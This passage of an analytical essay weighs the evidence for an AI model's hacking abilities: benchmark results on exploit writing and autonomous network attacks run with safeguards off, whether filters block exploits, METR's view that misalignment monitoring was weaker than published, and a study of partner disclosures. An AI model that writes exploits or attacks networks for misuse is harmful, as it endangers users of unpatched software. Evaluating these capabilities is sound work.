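| 31.2% (half that rate) | 2,483 |
| 10% | 1,539 |

Anyone relying on Anthropic's first sample would have expected reviewers to lower far fewer of the model's severity ratings than they did in the second. In April, contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases. In the May sample, the model rated all 1,587 real flaws high or critical, but reviewers rated 493 of them, or 31%, below high. The April sample may have contained a different mix of flaws.

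Later figures give more reason to think the flaws are real. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% valid. If Anthropic had sent them the most convincing reports first, that share should have fallen as they reviewed more, but it rose. The comparison is rough because the November figure includes flaws of every severity and findings from other Claude models. It also doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious.

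Software maintainers seem to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). Applied to the 6,202, that share gives at most about 3,500 serious flaws. Garrity's sample was not random either, because it included only findings that maintainers had rated. But maintainers know how people use their software, and Anthropic says in its disclosure policy that it will generally defer to them when they disagree about severity.

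The number of valid findings on the dashboard may also be well above the number of distinct problems that somebody needs to fix. Valid findings include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix, perhaps because an attacker can't normally reach the faulty code. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its other totals after it found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another.

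No one can apply the 90.6% to all 23,019 candidates either. The firms had checked 28% of the findings that the model rated serious, but as flyingpenguin points out, that was only about 8% of everything it reported. Most of the rest were findings that the model rated less serious, and their error rate may have been higher or lower.

In April, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, complained that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" without saying how often Mythos reported flaws in sound code. The May sample partly addressed this complaint. It can't show how many flaws the model missed, because the firms looked only at what the model had reported. To measure misses, a tester needs programs with flaws that are known to the tester but not to the model.

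A small random sample would fix the main weakness in the estimate. If an outsider drew 300 of the unchecked findings at random and a firm assessed them, the result would probably be within five or six percentage points of the true rate. Those 300 assessments would be about a sixth of the number the firms had already completed by May.

### Public records

A CVE entry gives outsiders a specific flaw to examine without using Mythos or trusting Anthropic. One example is CVE-2026-5194, a critical flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A researcher who doubts the claim can compare the code before and after the patch and try to reproduce the forgery.

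However, these records arrive late. Under the usual disclosure deadlines, a flaw that Mythos found in April might not become public until July or later, and unchecked reports will take longer. Someone who judged Mythos by its CVEs in May would therefore have concluded that it had found very little. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard listed 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, which are similar notices issued through the site that hosts much of the world's open-source code. By then, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings.

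The records are also hard to count. One finding can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, so the 733 identifiers do not represent 733 separate flaws. A finding can also have two CVEs, as with a FreeBSD flaw listed as both CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. Some maintainers fix a flaw without publishing any notice, and Anthropic then relies on Claude to spot the patch. Anthropic's own lists have also disagreed, with Garrity finding 70 CVEs on one and 82 on another.

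A CVE entry doesn't have to include which tool found the flaw. VulnCheck, Garrity's company, noted in June that CVE attribution in the ledger was incomplete, so a search for Anthropic's name may miss some of its discoveries. Mythos may also get too much credit for other entries. AISLE, another security company, had found a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL library and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. By September, Garrity had counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Mythos may have found those flaws independently, which would be evidence of skill, but the maintainers patched them without its help.

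Public records give outsiders almost no help in checking claims about banks. The CVE list generally covers software used outside the organization that wrote it, and a program that a bank wrote to settle its own trades has no outside users to warn. If Mythos found 500 serious flaws in that program and the bank fixed them all, the public record would be the same as if Mythos had found none.

### The report due in July

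At the launch, Anthropic promised to fill some of these gaps within 90 days, with a public report on what it had learned and on the fixes and improvements it could disclose. flyingpenguin advised companies to put off any decision that depended on Mythos until the deadline, 6 July.

No separate report appears to have followed, by that date or since. Anthropic may regard its 22 May update, published on day 45, as keeping the promise, and that would be a reasonable view. In the update, Anthropic explained its main lesson, that checking and patching flaws had become the slow part of the work. It also counted the open-source fixes, introduced the dashboard and described improvements at several partners, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

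But Anthropic called this "an initial update" and said it would provide much more detail once users had widely installed the patches. The largest gap was in the partners' results. The update omitted their overall rate of false alarms and the total number of flaws they had fixed. The partners' findings were the main product of the restricted release, and outsiders had no other way to learn about them.

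Later publications did not supply the missing information. Anthropic's June announcement of new partners came within the 90 days but dealt mainly with expanding the programme. More than six weeks after the deadline, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced new product features and a $35 million fund for open-source security. It gave no count of flaws found or fixed and did not mention the promised report. The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gave a total of more than 33,000 high and critical flaws, over three times the May figure. It credited them to Claude in general, without separating Mythos from the company's other models, and did not state how many of the flaws people had confirmed.

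Anthropic therefore met its deadline with an interim account and does not seem to have published the fuller one.

### Asking someone who has seen the secret

Some claims are too dangerous to test in public for now. On 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the two companies announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

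The usual 90 days would be far too short here. The maker of the payment program can add a length check in an afternoon, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing software and equipment all over the world. Publishing a hash of the mathematics would let the companies prove later that they had it in December, but a bank couldn't use the hash today to work out whether it needs to hurry.

Both companies had told the US government before the announcement. According to The Record (2026), a security news site, American officials briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat.

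This is strong evidence that the claim had substance and was not just publicity for unreleased models. An agency responsible for protecting a government's secrets has little to gain from promoting two companies, and it would look foolish if the weaknesses turned out to be trivial. The companies also acted on the claim themselves by moving their switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027.

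But the public has been told little more than that the claim was confirmed. It is unclear how much the British agency checked itself and how much it took from the American briefing, so the two governments may not have checked the claim independently. It is also unclear from the agency's confirmation how much of the work the models did and how much was done by the people working with them. The Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which narrows the possibilities but does not identify what is weak.

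A reviewer is more useful when it explains its reasons. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in October and gave its reasons. Anthropic had published the report, which covered Mythos 5 and other models, in August with some material removed. The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, points out that the previous rating was "very low".

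METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models were not yet capable of such harm than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had no way of knowing that they were too confident in the monitoring.

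In November, METR published a second assessment, based on Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that the August report had understated this acceleration. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers couldn't work through the estimate themselves.

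Like the UK institute, METR depended on Anthropic for access. Its reviews are still easier to believe than a partner's praise, because METR used that access to reach conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and was able to publish them.

Neither review examined how well Mythos finds flaws in software, but the same arrangement would suit Project Glasswing. A reviewer with access to the partners' records could publish the missing overall figures, such as the partners' combined rate of false alarms. Anthropic could not arrange this alone, because the records belong to the partners and each would have to agree.

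## Was Mythos Preview a real advance or marketing?

Mythos Preview could be both a real advance and marketing, since a company can build a much better model and also profit from publicizing it. There are four separate questions: whether the model was better than its rivals, by how much, whether it was too dangerous to release, and whether the publicity served Anthropic. Government and university researchers tested the model, so outsiders can judge its skill fairly well, but they can only guess what Anthropic's managers hoped to gain.

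### What withholding a model proves

How much Anthropic's refusal to sell the model proves depends on how often a company would withhold a model that was nothing special.

Suppose developers finish 100 new models, of which 50 are large advances in hacking skill and 50 are ordinary. They withhold 40 of the large advances. They also withhold 20 of the ordinary models, either for publicity or out of excessive caution. For an outsider who knows only that a model is being withheld, the chance that it is a large advance rises from 50% to 67%, because 40 of the 60 withheld models are large advances.

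If withholding were such good publicity that developers withheld 35 of the ordinary models, the chance would be 40 in 75, or 53%, and the outsider would have learned almost nothing. If it hurt developers so much that they withheld only 5, the chance would be 40 in 45, or 89%.

Limiting the release did cost Anthropic money. It sold no model of this class to the public for nine weeks and offered partners up to $100 million in free use. But the model was so expensive to run that Anthropic might have struggled to supply it to millions of customers anyway, in which case it gave up less than it seemed to.

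An outsider can learn much more from an independent test. Suppose government testers would report a clear improvement in 32 of the 40 large advances that developers withheld, but in only 2 of the 20 ordinary models they withheld. If the testers report a clear improvement, the chance that the model is a large advance is 32 in 34, or 94%.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. The company published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

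The restriction didn't last. In August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI released the original and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and propaganda written with it did not become widespread after the release.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and worked at OpenAI when it withheld the full model at first, so sceptics had an obvious comparison when Anthropic withheld Mythos. But GPT-2 was a real technical advance, and OpenAI built its later models on the same approach. OpenAI judged the model's ability correctly but was wrong, or at least much too early, about the danger. The case is a good reason to assume that developers sometimes withhold fairly harmless models, even in good faith.

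The GPT-2 case is a weaker guide to Mythos because nobody in 2019 could measure how much propaganda the model would cause, whereas a tester can run an exploit and see whether it works.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began its tests of Mythos Preview with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

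These exercises test one skill at a time, while a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore also used a cyber range (a simulated computer network) called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

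The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The model also failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

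Six successes against three is limited evidence that one model is better. If the two models were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower adds some support, since no other model had completed it.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well on shorter tasks. AISI had six tasks that it thought would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit. These tasks are too easy to show which model is better.

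### Writing exploits

Anthropic's evidence in April included a test in which Mythos Preview wrote exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser far more often than Opus 4.6 did. Sceptics pointed out that its successes relied heavily on two bugs that Mozilla had already patched. A model that could exploit only those two bugs could have scored almost as well, and its exploits would not have worked against an up-to-date browser.

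Such tests normally use patched bugs, because exploits for unpatched ones would endanger users. Patched bugs also matter in practice, since many users install patches late. But the sceptics were right that many successes with the same two bugs are weak evidence of how the model would do with a third.

A better test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), appeared in May. It used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome and several other browsers that runs the code in web pages. Each model received a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, so it didn't have to find the flaw. An automatic grader then checked for 16 capabilities, from running the faulty line of code, to crashing the program, to making it execute any instructions the attacker chooses. V8's normal defences stayed on, including a sandbox that confines the damage from a bug to one area of memory.

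Each model had three tries per flaw. Mythos Preview reached the top rung, full code execution, on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models reached it in the same set-up, though GPT-5.5 did so once when run inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview's 18 successes covered several types of flaw, so the objection to the Firefox test doesn't apply here.

Lee and Brumley's test also partly addresses the worry that the model succeeded only because it had read about old flaws during training. For one flaw, every known public exploit worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that he and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used and dismissed it as too complex.

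Anthropic ran the Claude models on this test itself, though Lee and Brumley verified the results. AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then rebuilt the test and ran it independently. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached 57.2% of the available capabilities, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in May.

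That gap of 16.5 percentage points is far too large to be luck, but it is smaller than the gap on the benchmark's own leaderboard. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 capabilities there and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, a gap of about 27 points. The two runs used different software, which may explain the difference. The CAISI figure is safer to quote because neither company produced it.

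CAISI also ran 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of software in *ExploitGym*. They collected 898 real flaws and gave each model two hours to turn each one into a working exploit, with the software's standard defences turned off.

| Successful exploits | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
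|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | 107 | 71 |
| V8 (185 flaws) | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (193 flaws) | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 157 | 120 |
| Total, including attacks that used a different flaw from the one supplied | 226 | 210 |
| Total after a repeat of the successful tasks with standard defences on | 45 | 21 |

The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on what counts as a success. Mythos Preview was only 8% ahead when the attacker could use any flaw, as a real attacker would. With the defences on, as they are on most real machines, it had more than twice as many successes. GPT-5.5 was clearly better at kernel flaws, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest kind, and it exploited 26 flaws that no other model did.

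Two details of the set-up may have favoured Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues wrote that every model received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Two AI judges checked whether the other companies' models had exploited the right flaw, but only one, a Claude model, checked Anthropic's runs. In a comparison with human experts, that judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used some other flaw. At that rate, it would have wrongly credited Mythos Preview with about five successes, far too few to close a gap of 37.

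The test may also have understated Mythos Preview's abilities. When Wang and colleagues extended the time limit to six hours, Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end, while Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress after half an hour. They did not give GPT-5.5 the longer limit.

Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the paper, although its academic authors designed the test. The paper ranks Mythos Preview first, and the OpenAI employees who signed it had no reason to flatter a rival.

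### Finding flaws

It is harder to show that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws, the focus of most of the publicity. The most impressive figure comes from Mozilla, which said that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found. A few weeks earlier, Mozilla had fixed 22 that Opus 4.6 had found.

Mozilla has no need to exaggerate how many flaws its own browser contained, but the two searches were not a controlled comparison. If a company searches ten times as much code with a new model, it may find ten times as many flaws even if the model is no better. Epoch AI raised this problem in a June review of the public evidence. Glasswing came with a great deal of free usage, so a jump in discoveries could reflect more searching as well as a better model. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers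 but said it had found no new kinds of flaw.

The security company AISLE made the sharpest criticism. It reported that even small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, including the one in FreeBSD. If a cheap model can spot these flaws, perhaps Anthropic's achievement was to pay for a very large search.

However, AISLE had isolated the relevant code before showing it to the models. In the payment example, this is like handing someone the six lines that copy the sender's name and asking whether anything is wrong. Mythos Preview had to find those six lines among perhaps a hundred thousand. A small model that checked every function in the program might find the flaw too, but it would probably also raise many false alarms, which somebody would have to check. A fair comparison would give both models the whole program and the same budget,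 and count false alarms as well as real flaws found.

AISLE can reply that software can do the sorting. A defender could divide a program into pieces, send each to a cheap model and have a better model check the answers. This is a good argument about how to find flaws cheaply, and it weakens any claim that only Mythos could have found these flaws.

But the small models' success at recognising flaws does not extend to exploiting them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was probably the best at hacking of the models anyone could download, and it scored 21.4% on CAISI's run of ExploitBench, less than half Mythos Preview's score. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites an AISI estimate that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones on cyber tasks. AISI has also warned that how quickly open models caught up before February 2026 does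 not show whether they will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The sceptics' best real example is curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems in a more advanced way than the earlier tools. One program can't settle whether Mythos Preview was a real advance, and code searched so thoroughly may have few flaws left to find. But curl is still the closest thing to a direct public comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier tools.

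XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, called the model "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less powerful at confirming that an exploit works, and said the model sometimes overstated how much a finding mattered in practice, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). The weaker result on confirming exploits seems to contradict the exploit tests, probably because XBOW works on live websites, where many flaws come from how several sound components are configured. The Decoder reports that in XBOW's tests, taking away the running system hurt the model's performance more than taking away the source code, even when the flaw was purely in the code.

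Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. Anthropic's figures fit this reasonably well. In one of its private tests, models had to find a flaw in an open-source program and at least make the program crash. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time. That improvement is useful, but much smaller than the difference between 18 working exploits and none.

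Schneier therefore went beyond the evidence when he flatly denied in June that Mythos was better at finding flaws. His case would have been much weaker, though, if he had said the same about exploiting them.

### How large was the lead?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), so a model this capable would otherwise have been expected around November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval of 1 to 5 months).

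Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, and its best estimate is about four months ahead of GPT-5.5's. The lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the lead over the trend because the two models' intervals overlap. Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at writing exploits, which fits the ExploitBench results well but the kernel results poorly.

The review also explains why some early comparisons found the two models equally capable. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used the version Anthropic gave its partners, but on tests where both models scored near the maximum, so the scores couldn't show a large difference in ability. The gap became visible when researchers published harder tests.

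Epoch AI says the jump came largely from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency). Anthropic supplied the Mythos Preview results for all but the ranges. A cautious reader might therefore give more weight to the AISI and CAISI results, where Mythos Preview did better on the ranges and exploit writing but had no lead in capture-the-flag challenges.

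Price also matters in judging the lead. In Lee and Brumley's test, each Mythos Preview attempt cost $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's three attempts on each of 41 flaws therefore cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of its 18 working exploits. Inside Codex, GPT-5.5 cost about $10 an attempt, so its single exploit cost around $1,230. The two models cost about the same per exploit, but Mythos Preview produced 17 more, which GPT-5.5 had failed to write in any of its attempts.

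### Investors, shares and secrets

Several organisations that praised Mythos Preview had a financial interest in its success. Amazon and Google were long-standing investors in Anthropic, and in November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion. All four were among the eleven outside launch partners, and three of them also resell Claude. A sceptic can fairly ignore everything these companies said about the model.

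Ignoring the partners' accounts barely weakens the case for a real advance in exploit writing. That case rests on evidence from AISI and CAISI, which are government bodies, and from Lee and Brumley, whose grader is a program that anyone can download and inspect. The case for an advance in finding flaws is weaker without the partners' accounts, because they make up more of the evidence.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain a great deal if investors believed it was far ahead of its competitors. Within days of the announcement, finance ministers and bank chiefs were discussing its product. Whatever Anthropic intended, the publicity served it well that spring.

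Anthropic had publicly warned that its models could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so it was badly placed to object in June when officials treated them that way. It lost more than two weeks of sales of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a result. A firm that only wanted attention might have made a claim less likely to hurt its business.

By November Anthropic had filed an amended registration statement, the document a company must give American regulators before it offers shares to the public. This makes exaggeration riskier. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or misleads by leaving out an important fact, people who buy the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show that they checked the claims with reasonable care, so their lawyers want documents supporting every number. Fraud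 law already covered what Anthropic told investors in April, but a plaintiff suing for fraud generally has to prove intent or recklessness.

The added legal risk applies mainly to precise claims. If Anthropic told investors that its model had found 10,000 serious flaws and the true figure was 3,000, it could face an expensive lawsuit. If it called the model a "leap", a court would probably treat the word as ordinary sales talk. A filing does almost nothing to discourage a company from overstating danger. Companies list every risk they can think of, because an investor who was warned has a weaker case later. A statement in the filing that Anthropic's models could cause serious harm would therefore be poor evidence that they can.

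The sceptics' remaining complaint, that Anthropic withheld the details, was largely true in April. A claim can still be true when secrecy makes it harder to believe, and the exploit tests avoid this problem by using old flaws that anyone can examine.

### Was it too dangerous to release?

There was a strong case for not releasing Mythos Preview without safeguards. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of the kind Lee and Brumley used, even after the patch is out. With the model, a criminal with no special training could have produced such exploits for $1,400 each and used them on anyone who had not yet updated their browser. The best model anyone could download was much weaker, so a public release would have given attackers a capability they could not get elsewhere.

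This argument has limits. A V8 exploit alone doesn't give an attacker control of a whole computer, because browsers have further layers of protection. Standard defences also stopped about 70% of the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote in Wang and colleagues' test. No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, the public model that came closest to Mythos Preview.

But the public got GPT-5.5 with filters. Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and repeated their test with the ordinary instructions. The filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit, 88% of them before the model took any action. The uneventful release of GPT-5.5 is therefore evidence that a model of this kind can be safe enough behind filters, but it is very little evidence of what would happen without them. Wang and colleagues also did not try to trick the filters, as a determined attacker would.

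Anthropic could perhaps have built such filters before April and sold a restricted version from the start, as it did with Fable 5 in June. It said in April that no existing safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can't check whether its own classifiers were inadequate at the time, or whether nine more weeks of work made them good enough. The evidence supports withholding the unrestricted model, but doesn't show that Anthropic had to withhold every version from the public.

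### Overtaken by December

OpenAI nearly matched Mythos Preview in under three months on CyScenarioBench, a test by the security company Irregular that requires a model to carry out a whole attack. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had a success rate of 29.2% and Mythos 5 had 36.7%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27% for OpenAI's June model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 59% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which is about twice Mythos Preview's score.

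ExploitBench also stopped being useful for comparing the best models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an online commentary, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on it but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The old flaws may be easier because the models' training data covered them, or the new set may be harder. If familiarity explains even part of the difference, all the spring scores, including GPT-5.5's, were somewhat too high, so the ranking could still be right.

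On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, the hardest range it has built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) contrasts it with The Last Ones, the weakly defended network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over, in April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and nobody deliberately left a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps.

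GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, less than Mythos Preview's average attempt at one V8 flaw in the spring. AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

As in April, AISI turned the models' safeguards off, and no security team was watching. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. So the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

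AISI has not reported any attempt on Zero Energy by Mythos Preview. The model would probably have failed, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on CyScenarioBench and never succeeded on Zero Energy. So by mid-November, OpenAI was selling the public a model that, with its safeguards off, was a considerably better attacker than the one Anthropic had refused to sell in April.

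## Did the head start make software safer?

Anthropic's first partners had been using Mythos Preview for about eight months by November, when OpenAI was selling the public a model that was better at attacking software. A head start makes software safer only if software makers fix the flaws the model finds, and users install the fixes, before attackers find the same flaws. The best evidence on large companies comes from Mosk, who studied the flaws they published before and after the launch. For open-source code, much of which volunteers write, Anthropic publishes a running count. The companies seem to have kept up with the flaws they published, but the volunteers fell far behind.

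### Comparing firms with and without the model

Thomas Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, collected 177,104 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2024 and October 2026. All but 720 are CVEs, and those 720 appear only in China's national database. He compared 13 firms that had Mythos Preview (the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model throughout. The main comparison covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch.

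A simple before-and-after count would mislead, because other AI tools were improving too and might have raised disclosures anyway. Mosk therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change among firms without the model as a guess at what would have happened to the others. Here is an example in invented numbers, for flaws disclosed per firm each month:

| | Before | After | Growth |
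|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the model | 20 | 48 | 2.4 times |
| Firms without the model | 10 | 12 | 1.2 times |

Disclosures by the firms without the model grew by a fifth. At the same rate, disclosures by the firms with the model would have risen from 20 to 24. They rose to 48, so by this method's estimate, the model doubled them.

The result depends on that assumption, which Mosk tested by pretending that the launch had happened a year earlier, in April 2025. He found no effect, as he should if the assumption holds. The two groups also showed no clear divergence in the months before the partners got the model.

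### What the partners disclosed

The partners' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws disclosed per firm each month on a base of 29. The estimate is rough because there are only 13 firms, and the true effect could be from about 40% to 240%.

High-impact flaws also rose, to about two and a half times their earlier level, an increase of 23 per firm each month. Mosk counts a flaw as "high-impact" if it could do more damage than the median CVE. This is a looser standard than "critical", but a stricter cut-off gave similar results. Flaws that can't be found without understanding what the software is for, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash can confirm.

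Most of the extra flaws the partners published were probably new discoveries rather than old reports they had held back. Mosk checked this by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry, which would be long for an old report. For the partners, the median fell from 75 days to 22.

It is less clear how many of the flaws Mythos found. The average partner's own staff went from about 4 credited flaws a month to 32, which is the best evidence in the study that the model helped. But outsiders, who did not have Mythos, went from about 18 to 54. They account for roughly two fifths of the total rise, and the partners' own staff account for a third. The finders of the rest are unknown. Many of the outsiders had no credited finds in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, in which case part of Mosk's "effect of access" came from people without access.

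The Chinese firms also lacked access to all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%. This adjustment may overcorrect, because the partners were already using Mythos in March.

He also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China and found a smaller rise, of about 40%. That comparison ends in May, before many of the flaws Mythos found could have become public. He also counted Cloudflare, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as firms without the model, although all three had it by mid-May. Oracle, another of the 26, may have had it too, since Anthropic mentioned Oracle's faster repairs in its May summary of evidence from partners and testers.

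### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. Firms with widely used software tend to have large security teams, so they might have pulled ahead of the Chinese firms that spring even without Mythos. But no single partner accounts for the result. When Mosk left the partners out one at a time, the estimated rise ranged from about 100% without Google to about 140% without the Linux Foundation.

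The comparison firms are also an odd match for the partners. Five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws in the main comparison. Chinese law requires software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers may share abroad. These rules would not bias a comparison of growth rates if they stayed the same throughout, but a crackdown in April 2026 would have made the partners look better.

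Mosk found no sign of a general drop in reported flaws in Chinese products. The number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 a month to 62, and more independent researchers got credit for finding flaws in Chinese products. But VulDB, a private service that issues many of the CVE numbers for those products, went from issuing 172 in April to 18 in July before it recovered. That dip probably made the partners' lead in early summer look larger than it was.

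A bigger problem is that a firm can find a flaw without disclosing it. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos by 22 May, yet Mosk's data show no CVEs in its products in April or May and only about one a month after that. Cloudflare runs much of its software on its own machines, so it can fix flaws there without telling anyone else. CVE counts can also rise without more flaws being found, if a firm starts publishing flaws that it used to fix quietly.

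JPMorganChase is the extreme case, with no CVEs between January 2024 and September 2026. Leaving it out raises the estimated effect from 120% to about 134%. The five banks in the non-Chinese comparison group also had none. If Mythos had found 5,000 flaws in JPMorganChase's payment systems and the bank had fixed them all, Mosk's results would be the same. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether early access made banks' own software safer.

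### Did the extra flaws slow repairs?

A software maker that suddenly has twice as many flaws to fix might take longer to fix each one. To test this, Mosk used 658 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records when it does so. The partners were no slower to fix these flaws than before, relative to other software makers, and he could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

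The security teams of Linux versions such as Debian and Ubuntu have to pass on fixes that others write. These teams did not have Mythos, but they typically passed on fixes for flaws in the partners' software within a day.

Both measures leave out unfixed flaws. A company that finds 1,000 flaws, fixes 100 of them in ten days each and leaves the other 900 in a queue would still have a repair time of only ten days. About fifty partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across his 13 firms. The two figures cover different firms, and many of the 10,000 flaws may be in private code that never gets a CVE, but some were probably still waiting for a fix.

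Mosk also could not see whether anybody installed the patches. In the payment example, the program's maker could release its fix on 20 April and score well on his measure even if half the banks kept running the faulty version into the summer.

### What attackers did

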